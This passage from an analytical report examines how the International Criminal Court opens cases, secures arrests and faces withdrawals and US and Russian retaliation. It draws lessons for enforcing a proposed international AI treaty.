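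The judges' legal basis for closing the original Afghanistan investigation looks weak. They relied on a regulation, adopted by the Court's judges in June, that lets them close the record of a situation after the Prosecutor informs them that the office expects no further work on it. But in August prosecutors wrote that such a notice would not be appropriate until the dispute over splitting the investigation had ended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (2026) quotes that passage and argues that only the Prosecutor can make that decision. Rawadari's *The ICC Must Reverse the Closure of the Original Afghanistan Situation* (2026), a statement by Afghan civil society groups, adds that the judges acted before an appeal against the split had ended and while victims' representatives still had three weeks to comment on it. Prosecutors have also appealed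 against the closure. Even if they lose, the regulation lets them reopen the investigation later.

We may never know whether American pressure influenced the judges' decision. Washington had imposed sanctions on the Court a month earlier, and Brezar cites a report that American officials had demanded an end to the Afghan and Palestinian investigations as a condition of lifting sanctions on staff. But the judges also ended the investigation of Islamic State, which no government was protecting, and Rawadari and its co-signatories say explicitly that they are not claiming the sanctions determined the outcome. The length of the process is more useful for forecasting. Twenty years after prosecutors first looked at Afghanistan, and six after the Court authorised a full investigation, they had not requested a warrant against any American.

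### Does the Court target Africa?

The ICC investigated nothing outside Africa in its first decade. Its 2025 report lists 16 situations, nine of them in Africa. An earlier investigation in the Central African Republic and one opened in 2026 on Lithuania's complaint about Belarus bring the total to 18, ten of them in Africa. The table counts Afghanistan once and gives the year each investigation opened.

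| Who asked for the investigation | In Africa | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The government of the territory | Uganda 2004, Democratic Republic of the Congo 2004, Central African Republic 2007 and 2014, Mali 2013 | Palestine 2021, Lithuania 2026 |
| Other members of the Court | None | Venezuela 2021, Ukraine 2022 |
| The Security Council | Darfur 2005, Libya 2011 | None |
| Nobody; the Prosecutor began it | Kenya 2010, Côte d'Ivoire 2011, Burundi 2017 | Georgia 2016, Bangladesh/Myanmar 2019, Afghanistan 2020, Philippines 2021 |

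All nine investigations the Court opened before 2016 were in Africa, compared with one of the nine it has opened since. But almost all of its cases have been against Africans, according to the University of Minnesota. African leaders have complained about this for years, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger gave it as a reason for leaving the Court.

The usual reply to the criticism that the Court focuses on Africa is that African governments asked for most of its investigations there. Five of the ten African investigations began with a request from the government concerned, and Côte d'Ivoire had accepted the Court's jurisdiction before it joined. Mali, which is now leaving the Court, was one of the five. Fatou Bensouda, the Gambian lawyer who was Prosecutor from 2012 to 2021, answered critics by saying that the victims are African too.

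Governments that invite the Court to investigate usually want it to prosecute their enemies. Uganda asked for help against the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group. Prosecutors charged five of its commanders and no Ugandan soldiers, although human rights groups had accused the army of serious abuses as well. The Court also had its own reasons to pursue rebels. According to Völkerrechtsblog, its judges pressed the first Prosecutor in the early years to find lower-ranking suspects who could be brought to court quickly, and this contributed to the concentration on African rebel commanders. Since 2023 the Prosecutor's office has pursued higher-ranking leaders in its Ukraine, Palestine, Afghanistan and Philippines investigations. The Court expected only 80 days of trial hearings in 2025, compared with a recent average of 369. A prosecutor who wants trials has a lasting incentive to choose suspects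 without powerful allies.

Measuring bias would require an agreed list of the situations that deserved an investigation, and none exists. Africa has 33 of the Court's 125 members, more than any other region, while many governments in Asia and the Middle East never joined. Colombia had a long civil war and grave crimes, but prosecutors closed their inquiry there in 2021 because Colombian courts were acting. Some would count Colombia as a situation the Court neglected, and others as one it rightly left to national courts under the principle of complementarity.

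The answer depends heavily on that missing number. If 60 per cent of the situations the Court could properly have taken up before 2016 were African, the chance that nine picked at random would all be African is about 1 per cent. If the true share was 90 per cent, the chance is about 39 per cent. Governments asked for five of the nine and the Security Council for two, so the Prosecutor chose only Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire. Even at the 60 per cent share, two situations picked at random would both be African 36 per cent of the time, so these counts don't show that the Prosecutor singled out Africa.

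The ICC prosecutor's office also exercised discretion by waiting. It opened the Libyan investigation within a week of the referral, but took eleven years to ask judges to authorize one in Afghanistan. Georgia and Russia fought their war in 2008, and the investigation there opened in 2016. Some delay is natural when a case needs more evidence or a working government might prosecute, but it is hard to believe that this explains all of the difference.

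The Security Council can suspend the Court's cases, and its responses to requests from the United States and African governments allow a cleaner comparison. In 2002 the United States threatened to block UN peacekeeping in Bosnia unless its personnel were protected from prosecution. The Council unanimously asked the Court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from non-member countries for a year, and renewed the request in 2003. In 2013 African governments asked the Council to suspend the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. The request failed with seven votes in favour, two short of the nine required, and eight abstentions. The two requests differed, since Kenya wanted to stop existing cases and the United States wanted to prevent hypothetical ones. Even so, African leaders understandably concluded that influence counted for more than the merits.

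Bias in favour of the powerful explains the International Criminal Court's choice of cases better than bias against Africa. It explains why the court has charged neither Ugandan soldiers nor CIA interrogators, and it would also lead us to expect an African government with a strong protector to fare better than one without.

### How often does a protected state face a case?

Forecasting compliance with an AI treaty requires knowing how cases are opened against powerful states. The list below covers ten well-documented situations in which a UN inquiry or the Court's prosecutors found serious grounds to suspect a permanent member of the Security Council, or a government that a permanent member was likely to protect.

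| Suspected government | Place of the alleged crimes | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Syria | Referral vetoed, 2014 |
| North Korea | North Korea | No vote on a referral |
| Saudi-led coalition | Yemen | No vote on a referral |
| Myanmar | Myanmar and Bangladesh | Prosecutor asked for a warrant, 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Iraq | Prosecutor closed a preliminary inquiry, 2020 |
| United States | Afghanistan | Investigation, closed in 2026 subject to appeal |
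| Russia | Georgia | Warrants for three officials of a Russian-backed breakaway region |
| Belarus | Lithuania | Investigation opened, 2026 |
| Russia | Ukraine | Warrants for Vladimir Putin and five other Russians |
| Israel | Palestine | Warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister |

The Court opened a full investigation in six of the ten. In two of those, Ukraine and Palestine, the judges publicly issued warrants for officials of the suspected government, but none of the warrants has led to a trial.

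Two out of ten is 20 per cent, but with so few cases, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 6 to 51 per cent. The list is also not a random sample, because situations that nobody pursued are easy to overlook, and including more of them would lower the rate. The definition of a protected state relies partly on hindsight, which tends to lower the measured rate. China bought much of Sudan's oil in 2005 and could have vetoed the Darfur referral, but it abstained. Sudan is therefore not on the list, although some observers at the time would have called it protected.

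The figures vary much more with who held the power to open the case. For Syria, North Korea, Yemen, and the crimes committed wholly inside Myanmar, the Court needed a referral from the Council and never got one. It could reach seven situations at least partly without the Council, and it opened investigations in six of them. In Ukraine and Palestine, unlike in Afghanistan, the government of the territory wanted the Court to act against the stronger side, and other members had also referred the situation.

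A rule that lets an injured government start a case alone therefore seems far more promising than one that requires the accused's allies to agree. On this evidence, it would usually lead to an investigation, even of a powerful state, and perhaps a quarter of the time to a formal accusation against that state's officials. The consensus rule for inspections in the draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the Security Council's procedure, and an inspection that the United States or China opposed would have almost no chance of happening.

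## What happens when a government refuses to arrest a suspect?

Once the International Criminal Court's judges issue a warrant, the case stops until a government arrests the suspect. The longest record of governments declining to make an arrest is in the case of Omar al-Bashir, president of Sudan from 1989 to 2019. He travelled abroad for a decade while under the Court's warrant, and its judges had to rule on one host government after another.

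### Bashir's warrant, step by step

In March 2009 the judges issued a warrant for Bashir over crimes in Darfur, and in July 2010 they issued a second for genocide. The Court's registry asked member states to arrest and surrender him. A member that finds a wanted person on its territory must detain him and take him promptly before one of its own judges. That judge checks that the police arrested the right person and respected his rights, but may not consider whether the Court should have issued the warrant. The government then delivers him to The Hague. If the government sees a legal obstacle, Article 97 of the Rome Statute requires it to consult the Court without delay. The Court's judges have held that the duty to arrest continues during those talks.

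Many of Bashir's trips were to countries outside the Court, such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but he also visited member countries. The African Union had told its own member governments in July 2009 not to cooperate in his arrest. Chad received him in July 2010, followed over the next seven years by Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, South Africa, Uganda and Jordan. None of them arrested him.

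The judges usually asked the host government to explain itself. They could then find it non-compliant, as they did with Malawi and Chad in 2011, and later with Congo, Djibouti, Uganda, South Africa and Jordan. Nigeria avoided such a finding after telling the judges that Bashir had come for an African Union summit and left suddenly while officials were still considering what to do.

Because the Security Council had referred the Darfur case to the court, the judges could send their findings to the Council as well as to the Assembly of States Parties. The Council acted on none of them. In December 2014 the Prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending her Darfur investigations because nobody was arresting the suspects. Prosecutors were still asking the Council to help enforce the Darfur warrants in 2025, according to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Bureau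 on non-cooperation* (2025).

The army overthrew Bashir in April 2019. Sudan's new cabinet agreed in 2021 to hand him over, but a coup two months later removed the cabinet, and he has never reached The Hague.

### The rulings on South Africa and Jordan

Bashir came closest to being arrested abroad in June 2015, when he flew to Johannesburg for an African Union summit. A human rights group, the Southern Africa Litigation Centre, asked the High Court in Pretoria to order his arrest, and a judge barred him from leaving the country until the court had decided. The next day he took off from a military airbase while the government's lawyer was telling the court that he was still in South Africa. In March 2016 the Supreme Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. The government appealed again but then dropped the appeal.

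In July 2017 the International Criminal Court found that South Africa had failed in its duty to arrest a suspect, but chose not to refer the matter to any other body. The judges thought it important that South Africa's own courts had settled the question and that the government had accepted the result. They also noted that earlier referrals had led to no measures against any state.

Jordan hosted Bashir at an Arab League summit in March 2017. That December the judges found that Jordan should have arrested him, and referred the matter to both the Assembly and the Council. In May 2019 the appeal judges upheld the finding but, by a majority, reversed the referral, because Jordan had consulted the Court much as South Africa had and the lower judges had treated the two countries differently. Amnesty International's *Key Recommendations* (2024) cites this ruling and urges governments to declare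 in advance that they will arrest anyone wanted by the Court.

Jordan's main defence was immunity. International custom protects a serving head of state from arrest in other countries, and Sudan had never joined the Court or waived this protection. Two articles of the Rome Statute also seem to conflict. Under Article 27, a suspect's official position does not stop the Court from trying him, but Article 98 bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would make a government violate another country's immunity, unless that country consents.

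The judges rejected the immunity defence every time, but their reasons changed. In the Malawi case they held that customary law makes an exception to immunity for international courts. In the Congo case they held that the Security Council had implicitly removed Sudan's immunity by ordering it to cooperate. In the South African case they held that the Council's referral had put Sudan in much the same position as a member of the court. The appeal judges in the Jordanian case relied on both customary law and the Council's resolution.

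Whether a leader's immunity blocks an arrest depends on whose behalf the police act. If they act for the Court, no state is asserting power over another state's leader, so immunity between states does not arise. If they act for their own government, a treaty is removing a protection from a country that never agreed to it. The Security Council's resolution seems a good answer to that objection in Bashir's case, because the UN Charter bound Sudan to obey it. No such resolution covers Russia or Israel, and in November 2024 France suggested that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had immunity because Israel had not joined the Court. A government looking for a reason to refuse needs only a respectable argument for immunity, and in the Russian and Israeli cases it has one.

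### Mongolia, Hungary, Italy and Tajikistan

The Court has found against four more of its members since October 2024.

| Member | What it did | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | Hosted Vladimir Putin, September 2024 | October 2024 | Referral to the Assembly, which took note |
| Hungary | Hosted Netanyahu, April 2025 | July 2025 | Referral; its ambassador addressed the Assembly's Bureau |
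| Italy | Arrested and then released Osama Elmasry Njeem, January 2025 | October 2025 | Referral in January 2026; invitation to the Bureau in April |
| Tajikistan | Hosted Putin, October 2025 | By May 2026 | Referral; invitation to the Bureau in May; withdrawal in November |

JURIST's *ICC finds Mongolia violated Rome Statute by failing to arrest Putin* (2024) reports Mongolia's claim that it had met its obligations by consulting the Court under Article 97. Mongolia also pointed out that it imports nearly all its fuel, and some of its electricity, from its neighbours. The judges unanimously ruled against Mongolia. It then sought leave to appeal, tried to disqualify some of the judges and asked the Court to reconsider two of the resulting decisions. The last of these requests failed in March 2025. The Assembly had met by then and "took note" of the finding.

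The Assembly has a procedure for preventing such visits as well as responding to them. Four or five governments act as focal points, watching for travel by wanted people and warning the other members. The Assembly's president wrote to Hungary's foreign minister on 31 March 2025, three days before Netanyahu arrived, and to Tajikistan's the day before Putin arrived there. In each case she published the letter only once the visit had begun. Private pressure failed both times, though it may sometimes work better than public pressure.

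On the day Netanyahu landed, Hungary announced that it would leave the Court. After the referral, the Assembly's executive committee, the Bureau, invited the Hungarian ambassador to a meeting on 3 September 2025. Under the Assembly's rules, such meetings must not become a debate on the merits of the Court's request, but the ambassador called the warrant a political tool and not a legal act. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Agenda and decisions* (2025), the Bureau took note of the statement, the president thanked him, and the members agreed to discuss non-cooperation again in December.

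For that December session, the focal points drafted a sentence in which the Assembly "takes note" of the finding against Hungary, the same wording it had used for Mongolia. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Strengthening the International Criminal Court and the Assembly of States Parties* (2025) records that the Assembly adopted its general resolution by consensus. Hungary was still a member, and a text that needs consensus is unlikely to condemn a government that can block it.

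Italy's refusal is harder to excuse, because the suspect, Njeem, was not a head of state and the police had already caught him. He had helped to run prisons in Tripoli where prosecutors say guards tortured and murdered detainees. The judges issued a warrant on 18 January 2025, and the Italian police arrested him the next day. Two days later Italy released him and flew him home to Libya. It also failed to carry out a request to search him and seize any evidence.

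Italy's explanations included problems in its own law, national security, and a competing extradition request from Libya. But the prosecution pointed out that the Libyan request reached the justice ministry only on 22 January, after the suspect's release (University of Padua Human Rights Centre, *The International Criminal Court confirms that Italy should respond to the Assembly*). Italy had not used the Article 97 procedure for consulting the Court.

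All three judges found that Italy had broken its duty, but two of them wanted to know what proceedings Italy was conducting at home before deciding whether to refer the matter. Italy replied that its parliament had blocked a case against two ministers and an under-secretary on the ground that they had acted in the public interest. In January 2026 the judges voted two to one for referral. The ICC's *Decision to refer Italy's non-compliance with a request for cooperation* (2026) explains that a referral is "not intended to be the standard response" to a refusal, and that judges should consider whether it would help to obtain cooperation. The majority concluded that Italy might not surrender a suspect if the same thing happened again, because it had promised to cooperate only within the limits of its security interests, its "geopolitical position" and its domestic law.

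The test is a sensible way to obtain cooperation but a weak deterrent. A government that refuses once, apologises and promises to do better can avoid even the referral. The Italian case also shows that a government may refuse to arrest a suspect who has no powerful protector. Libya could not threaten Italy as Russia could threaten Mongolia, but Italy relies on Libyan forces to stop migrants from crossing the Mediterranean, and keeping those forces content seems to have been reason enough to refuse.

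### Kenya and the missing evidence

A government can also defeat a case after the suspects have come to court. Violence after Kenya's election in December 2007 killed more than 1,100 people. The judges summoned six Kenyans, who all appeared voluntarily, and sent four to trial. Two of the four, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, were elected president and deputy president in 2013. The prosecutors then needed evidence from the government these two men led.

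In Kenyatta's case, prosecutors asked for his phone, bank, tax, land, company and other records for the years around the violence. Kenya supplied only some of them. In December 2014 the trial judges held that Kenya had fallen short of good-faith cooperation, but they refused to refer it to the Assembly or delay the trial again. Two days later Bensouda withdrew the charges. She appealed the refusal to refer Kenya and won in August 2015, in the judgment that set the test judges later applied to Italy. The trial judges referred Kenya in September 2016, 21 months after the charges were withdrawn.

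Ruto's trial began, but by the end of the prosecution's case, 17 people who had agreed to testify had withdrawn. In April 2016 the judges ended the trial by two votes to one. Chile Eboe-Osuji, one of the two judges in the majority, declared a mistrial because of interference with witnesses and political meddling. The Court also issued warrants for three Kenyans accused of bribing or trying to bribe witnesses. One of them, the lawyer Paul Gicheru, gave himself up in 2020 and died before the judges reached a verdict. The other two were still at large at the end of 2025.

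The Kenyan government was not solely to blame for the failure. The trial judges criticised the prosecutors for a lack of diligence, and nobody has proved that Kenyatta or Ruto arranged the interference. The case is still relevant to an AI agreement, because inspectors would ask for records far more often than for people. A government that supplied half of a data centre's logs, late, would be doing roughly what Kenya did, and it would be much harder to accuse than one that let a wanted president through its airport.

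### How often does the Court get its suspect?

By the end of 2025 the Court had made warrants for 65 people public, according to a count of the names in its cases. The table groups them by the position they held when the judges issued the warrant.

| Position | People | Reached the Court | Died first | Warrant dropped or case left to national courts | At large | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
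| Sitting leader | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Other official of a sitting government | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Rebel, militia member or former official | 41 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 16 | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| Accused only of tampering with witnesses | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| All | 65 | 23 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 23 of 55 (42%) |

The arrest rate excludes 10 of the 65 people, those who died before anyone could arrest them and those whom the Court stopped seeking. The overall rate is therefore 23 of 55, or 42 per cent. With all 65 included, it is 35 per cent. The count of 32 people at large matches the University of Minnesota's figure for early 2026. It includes Bashir and Edmond Beina, a militiaman from the Central African Republic, both of whom their own countries had detained.

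The five sitting leaders are Bashir, Muammar Gaddafi, Putin, Netanyahu and the Taliban's leader, Haibatullah Akhundzada. Of the serving officials in the second row, only Khaled El Hishri, a senior figure at a Libyan prison, has reached The Hague, and Germany arrested him. No government has surrendered its own serving leader or minister.

The top two rows together show 1 arrest in 15, or 7 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 30 per cent. Even that range is too narrow, because the cases are not independent. Five of the ten officials at large are Russians protected by one government. Some suspects could also be classified differently. Mathieu Ngudjolo and Germain Katanga faced charges from their time as militia leaders in Congo, but both had since become officers in the Congolese army. Counting them as officials raises the rate for that row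 from 9 to 23 per cent, which is still well below the rate for rebels and former officials.

Sealed warrants make the published rate too high. The judges often keep a warrant secret so that the suspect will not hide. If police arrest him, the Court publishes the warrant and he counts as a success, but if they don't, he may not be counted. Rodrigo Duterte's warrant was secret until the day of his arrest. With a hypothetical 20 unexecuted sealed warrants, the overall rate would fall from 42 to 31 per cent (23 of 75). The ICC reported in 2025 that confidential work before its pre-trial judges was increasing. In May 2026 it unsealed an older warrant for Ronald dela Rosa, another suspect in the Philippine case, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action (2026).

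Counting visits is a more direct test of whether governments obey. At least twelve members have received a sitting leader for whom the Court had a warrant, and none arrested him. Nine of them hosted Bashir, and the others were Mongolia, Hungary and Tajikistan.

That result overstates how disobedient the members are, because leaders choose where to go. In 2012 Malawi's new president, Joyce Banda, refused to receive Bashir, and the African Union moved its summit to Ethiopia, which is not a member of the court. Putin stayed away from a 2023 summit in Johannesburg after a South African opposition party went to court to force his arrest. A visit usually happens only when the host has already decided not to make an arrest, so zero out of twelve is weak evidence of what the other members would do. The avoided trips do suggest that a warrant limits a leader's travel even when nobody enforces it.

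### Leaving the Court

A government that expects more demands from the Court can withdraw from the Rome Statute with a year's notice. *Venezuela to withdraw from International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that when Venezuela decided to leave, the Court said obligations to cooperate with earlier investigations continue.

| Country | Formal notice or announcement | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
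| Burundi | October 2016 | Left in October 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Cancelled its withdrawal; still a member |
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | Leaves on 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso and Mali | 24 June 2026 | Leave on 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | Leaves on 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | Leaves in July 2027 |
| Nauru | September 2026 | Leaving |
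| Tajikistan | November 2026 | Leaving |

Burundi and the Philippines both gave notice that they were leaving the ICC after the Prosecutor had opened preliminary inquiries into their governments. The judges authorised a full investigation of Burundi two days before its withdrawal took effect. Eight years later, prosecutors still had no cooperation from its government, according to the ICC, and there was no public warrant. The Philippines sent Duterte to The Hague after a rival government had come to power. The appeal judges confirmed in April 2026 that the Court still had jurisdiction over him, and the Court set his trial for 30 November.

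Hungary's exit also depended on who held office. Viktor Orbán lost the 2026 election, and his successor, Péter Magyar, pushed through a bill to stay in the court. Parliament passed it on 27 May by 133 votes to 37, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court* (2026). The government notified the UN two days later, four days before the withdrawal was due to take effect. Two other countries had cancelled withdrawals in 2017. South Africa did so after its High Court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and the Gambia did so after a change of president.

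The three Sahel states have military governments, so neither route looks likely there soon. United Nations' *Niger : Retrait* (2026) reproduces Niger's complaint that others had turned the Court into an instrument, and Burkina Faso and Mali made similar accusations. According to Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries’ Withdrawal from ICC Betrays Victims* (2026), none of the three mentioned the growing condemnation of atrocities committed by their own security forces. Niger remains bound until next June, despite the title of Associated Press' *Niger becomes the third country to leave the International Criminal Court* (2026).

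Other governments have given different reasons. In its formal notice, which the United Nations (2026) circulated, Chad argues that African courts can now handle such crimes, and cites the trial of its former ruler Hissène Habré before a special court in Senegal. The argument is reasonable, though Chad's foreign minister had publicly linked the decision to an American request. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) groups Tajikistan with Chad, Venezuela and Nauru. But Tajikistan had its own reason to withdraw, because the judges had already found against it for receiving Putin.

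If all seven pending withdrawals go ahead and no country joins, the Court will have 118 members by the end of 2027. The one-year notice period at least gives its judges time to rule before a government leaves. They took under two months to rule on Mongolia, almost four on Hungary and nearly nine on Italy. Of the draft AI treaties described earlier, Miotti's would allow withdrawal on six months' notice and Finke's on four. Under either, a government could break the rules, announce its withdrawal and leave before a body working at the pace of the Italian case had ruled.

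## How do the great powers stay out of the Court's reach?

The United States, China and Russia never became parties to the Rome Statute, so they do not need to withdraw from it. Staying out protects their officials in most places. To protect them elsewhere, the three governments have used domestic law, agreements with other governments, vetoes in the Security Council and, increasingly, pressure on the Court and the people who work there.

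### Staying out

President Bill Clinton signed the Rome Statute on the last day of 2000 but never sent it to the Senate for approval. A government that has signed a treaty is supposed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. In May 2002 the Bush administration ended that duty by telling the UN that the United States would not become a party. Russia had also signed in 2000, and Vladimir Putin ordered the same step in November 2016, two days after the Court's prosecutors described Russian control of Crimea as an occupation. China voted against the treaty in 1998 and never signed it.

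At home, non-membership protects these governments almost completely. The Court could examine China's mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang only if China agreed or the Security Council, where China has a veto, referred the situation. Abroad, their exposure depends on whose territory their people are on. Iraq is not a member, so when American and British soldiers were both accused of abusing detainees there, prosecutors could examine only the British, whose country is a member. The Court has jurisdiction over Russia's bombing of cities in Ukraine but not over its bombing of cities in Syria.

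Uyghur exiles tried to use the territorial rule against China in 2020. They argued that Chinese officials had forced Uyghurs out of Tajikistan, a member of the Court, so part of the crime had happened there. That December, prosecutors declined to investigate because they did not think the events in Tajikistan amounted to a crime the Court could try.

### Can the Court try citizens of a country that never joined?

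Republican and Democratic administrations have both objected to the Court trying Americans. They argue from a basic rule of treaty law, that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United States has not consented to the Rome Statute, so, on this view, the Court has no authority over American soldiers and officials, no matter where they act. President Trump's executive order of February 2025 applies the same reasoning to Israel, according to Willkie's *United States enables sanctions against the International Criminal Court* (2025). The State Department called the Court "an intolerable threat to U.S. sovereignty" in a July 2026 release reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *State Department Launches Campaign to Dismantle International Criminal Court’s Threat* (2026).

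The Court's defenders reply that its authority comes from the country where the crime took place. Any state may try a foreigner for a crime committed on its soil, without asking the foreigner's government. A state that joins the Court lets it use that power when national courts do not. The United States itself has no duty under the Rome Statute to arrest anyone or hand over documents.

In Just Security's *What does the Trump Administration Statement on Dismantling the ICC Really Mean?*, several lawyers reject the idea that only a suspect's own country can try him. Eliav Lieblich of Tel-Aviv University points out that under such a rule, Ukraine could not prosecute a Russian soldier for crimes committed in Ukraine. Todd Buchwald, a former American ambassador who worked on war crimes, adds that the US Justice Department has often prosecuted other countries' personnel.

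The reply is weakest on the transfer of jurisdiction. A state's right to try a foreigner in its own courts does not obviously include a right to pass him to an international court. If Ghana prosecuted an American, Washington could negotiate with Ghana, but it has no comparable way to settle a case with judges in The Hague. Agreements governing American troops abroad also often give the United States the sole right to try them, and some American lawyers argue that a host country cannot pass on a power it has given up. The usual answer is that the host still has jurisdiction but has promised not to use it. The Court's appeal judges left this question for later when they authorised the Afghan investigation.

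Even so, the territorial argument seems the better one. No rule forbids the transfer, and 125 governments have joined a treaty that depends on it. Nema Milaninia, who has worked both for the Court's prosecutors and for the State Department, concedes in Just Security that jurisdiction over American troops "could raise real questions under international law". The American position has also been inconsistent. In March 2022, when the Court's new investigation in Ukraine mainly threatened nationals of Russia, another non-member, then-senator Marco Rubio co-sponsored a resolution describing the Court as a tribunal that upholds the rule of law. Lieblich asked in July 2026 whether the State Department would now call the warrant for Putin invalid.

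The defenders' case is weaker on immunity. A court can have jurisdiction over a crime without having the right to ask a member to arrest a serving president. The Bashir rulings left room to dispute whether the Court has that right when the Security Council has not referred the president's country to it.

If an AI agreement likewise covered every data centre on its members' territory, it would cover an American company's servers in a member country even if the United States had not joined. Washington would probably object, as it has objected to the Court.

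### American law and the non-surrender agreements

In August 2002, a month after the Court opened, President George W. Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act. It forbids American courts and agencies from helping the Court, for example by extraditing a suspect or answering a request for evidence, and bars the Court's investigators from working in the United States. It also authorises the president to use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free an American whom the Court is holding. Critics called it the Hague Invasion Act because those means could include force against the Netherlands. No president has needed to use that clause.

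Under the act, members of the Court would also lose American military aid unless they signed an agreement not to surrender Americans to it. The NATO countries, some other close allies and Taiwan were exempt, and the president could grant waivers, so the threat applied mainly to poorer countries. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 of them.

More than 100 governments signed such agreements, including some outside the Court. Afghanistan signed in September 2002, before it became a member. If the judges had issued a warrant for a CIA interrogator in Kabul, the Afghan government would have had a duty to the Court and a conflicting written promise to Washington.

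Article 98 of the Rome Statute gives these agreements their legal basis. It bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would make a government break an agreement that requires the consent of a "sending State". Diplomats took the term "sending State" from treaties about troops stationed abroad. The European Union argued in 2002 that the exception covers only people whom a government has sent, such as soldiers and diplomats. The American agreements usually cover every US national, including tourists, and often foreign contractors. On the European reading, a member breaks the Rome Statute if it relies on such an agreement to refuse to surrender a tourist. No case has tested this, because the Court has never asked a member to surrender an American.

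Congress dropped the military-aid penalty in 2008. Beth Van Schaack, the American ambassador for global criminal justice under President Biden, says in Just Security that officials had found many of the measures counterproductive, though the act and many of the agreements remain in place. By then the United States had also begun to support the Court when it suited American interests. It allowed the Darfur referral in 2005, and American forces helped deliver Dominic Ongwen, a commander of the Lord's Resistance Army, to The Hague in 2015. In December 2022 Congress amended the act so that officials could help the Court's investigation in Ukraine.

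### Sanctions and threats since 2020

Trump first imposed sanctions on the Court's staff in 2020, after its appeal judges authorised the investigation in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted them in April 2021. The current sanctions began in February 2025, three months after the judges issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. PolicyRisk (2026) cites a State Department notice for the dates of the 2025 rounds.

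| Date | Target of American sanctions | Judges listed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2020 | Prosecutor Fatou Bensouda and a senior colleague (lifted in 2021) | 0 |
| 6 February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 0 |
| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 4 |
| 9 July 2025 | A UN expert on the Palestinian territories | 4 |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 6 |
| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | 6 |
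| 18 December 2025 | Two judges | 8 |
| 18 August 2026 | The Court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye | 9 |
| 9 October 2026 | The Court itself | 9 |

With Akane's listing, half of the Court's 18 judges were under American sanctions, according to a Court statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *ICC condemns Rubio's sanctions targeting court president and prosecutor* (2026).

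In July 2025 a State Department legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, warned the Assembly of States Parties that "all options are on the table" if the Court did not drop its investigations and warrants against the United States and Israel, Middle East Eye reported. That December the US administration asked for an end to the Afghan investigation and the cases against Netanyahu and Gallant, according to an American official cited by Reuters (VINnews, *U.S. Warns ICC to Halt Probes of American, Israeli Leaders*, 2025).

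On 13 July 2026 Rubio, by now secretary of state, announced the campaign to dismantle the Court. According to Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail*, the State Department listed six measures, including calls on members to leave, travel bans on the Court's staff, more sanctions, and pressure on countries that depend on American protection. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Institutional sanctions against the ICC escalate the unprecedented assault on international justice* says that the campaign also threatens to cut members' foreign and security assistance, which would revive the method Congress gave up in 2008. Only the member states can dissolve the Court, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) notes.

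When Rubio announced the sanctions on the whole Court in October, he said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." Lee (2026) reported in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* that he expected allies to join in. Instead, Canada, Japan, Britain and five European Union countries jointly stated their strong disagreement. Italy signed the statement, nine months after the Court's judges had referred it to the Assembly for releasing a suspect.

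The Court has never charged an American or sought a warrant for one, but the administration has punished it anyway. Several of the lawyers in Just Security say there is no public sign that prosecutors are investigating Americans. Tom Dannenbaum of Stanford suggests that the campaign may mainly benefit Israeli officials, who do face warrants. But he also sees some risk for Americans, because US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, and some of the attacks may have taken place in members' waters or on vessels registered in member countries.

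It is harder to say whether the pressure works. Milaninia argues that it doesn't, because the Prosecutor set aside the allegations against Americans in September 2021, five months after Biden lifted the first sanctions. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a prosecutor who saw a predecessor lose access to banks may want to avoid the same treatment. In July, Adil Ahmad Haque of Rutgers predicted in Just Security that Washington would persuade no more than a few members to leave. Four have announced withdrawals since then, and at least one of them, Tajikistan, had its own reasons. The judges have also closed the line of inquiry into Americans in Afghanistan, which is part of what Washington had asked for, though the sanctions may not be the reason.

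Surviving retaliation is the last of the five steps of enforcement, but the Court's experience suggests that retaliation can begin much earlier. A threat made while prosecutors are still choosing cases lowers the chance that they open one. Multiplying the five probabilities, each estimated without regard to retaliation, would therefore overstate the chance of enforcement against a great power.

### Russia's warrants

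Russia has retaliated by prosecuting the Court's officials. In March 2023, three days after the judges issued the warrant for Putin, Russian investigators opened a criminal case against Khan and the three judges responsible. The interior ministry put Khan on its wanted list that May and later added several judges. In December 2025 a Moscow court convicted Khan and eight judges in their absence and sentenced them to between three and a half and fifteen years in prison.

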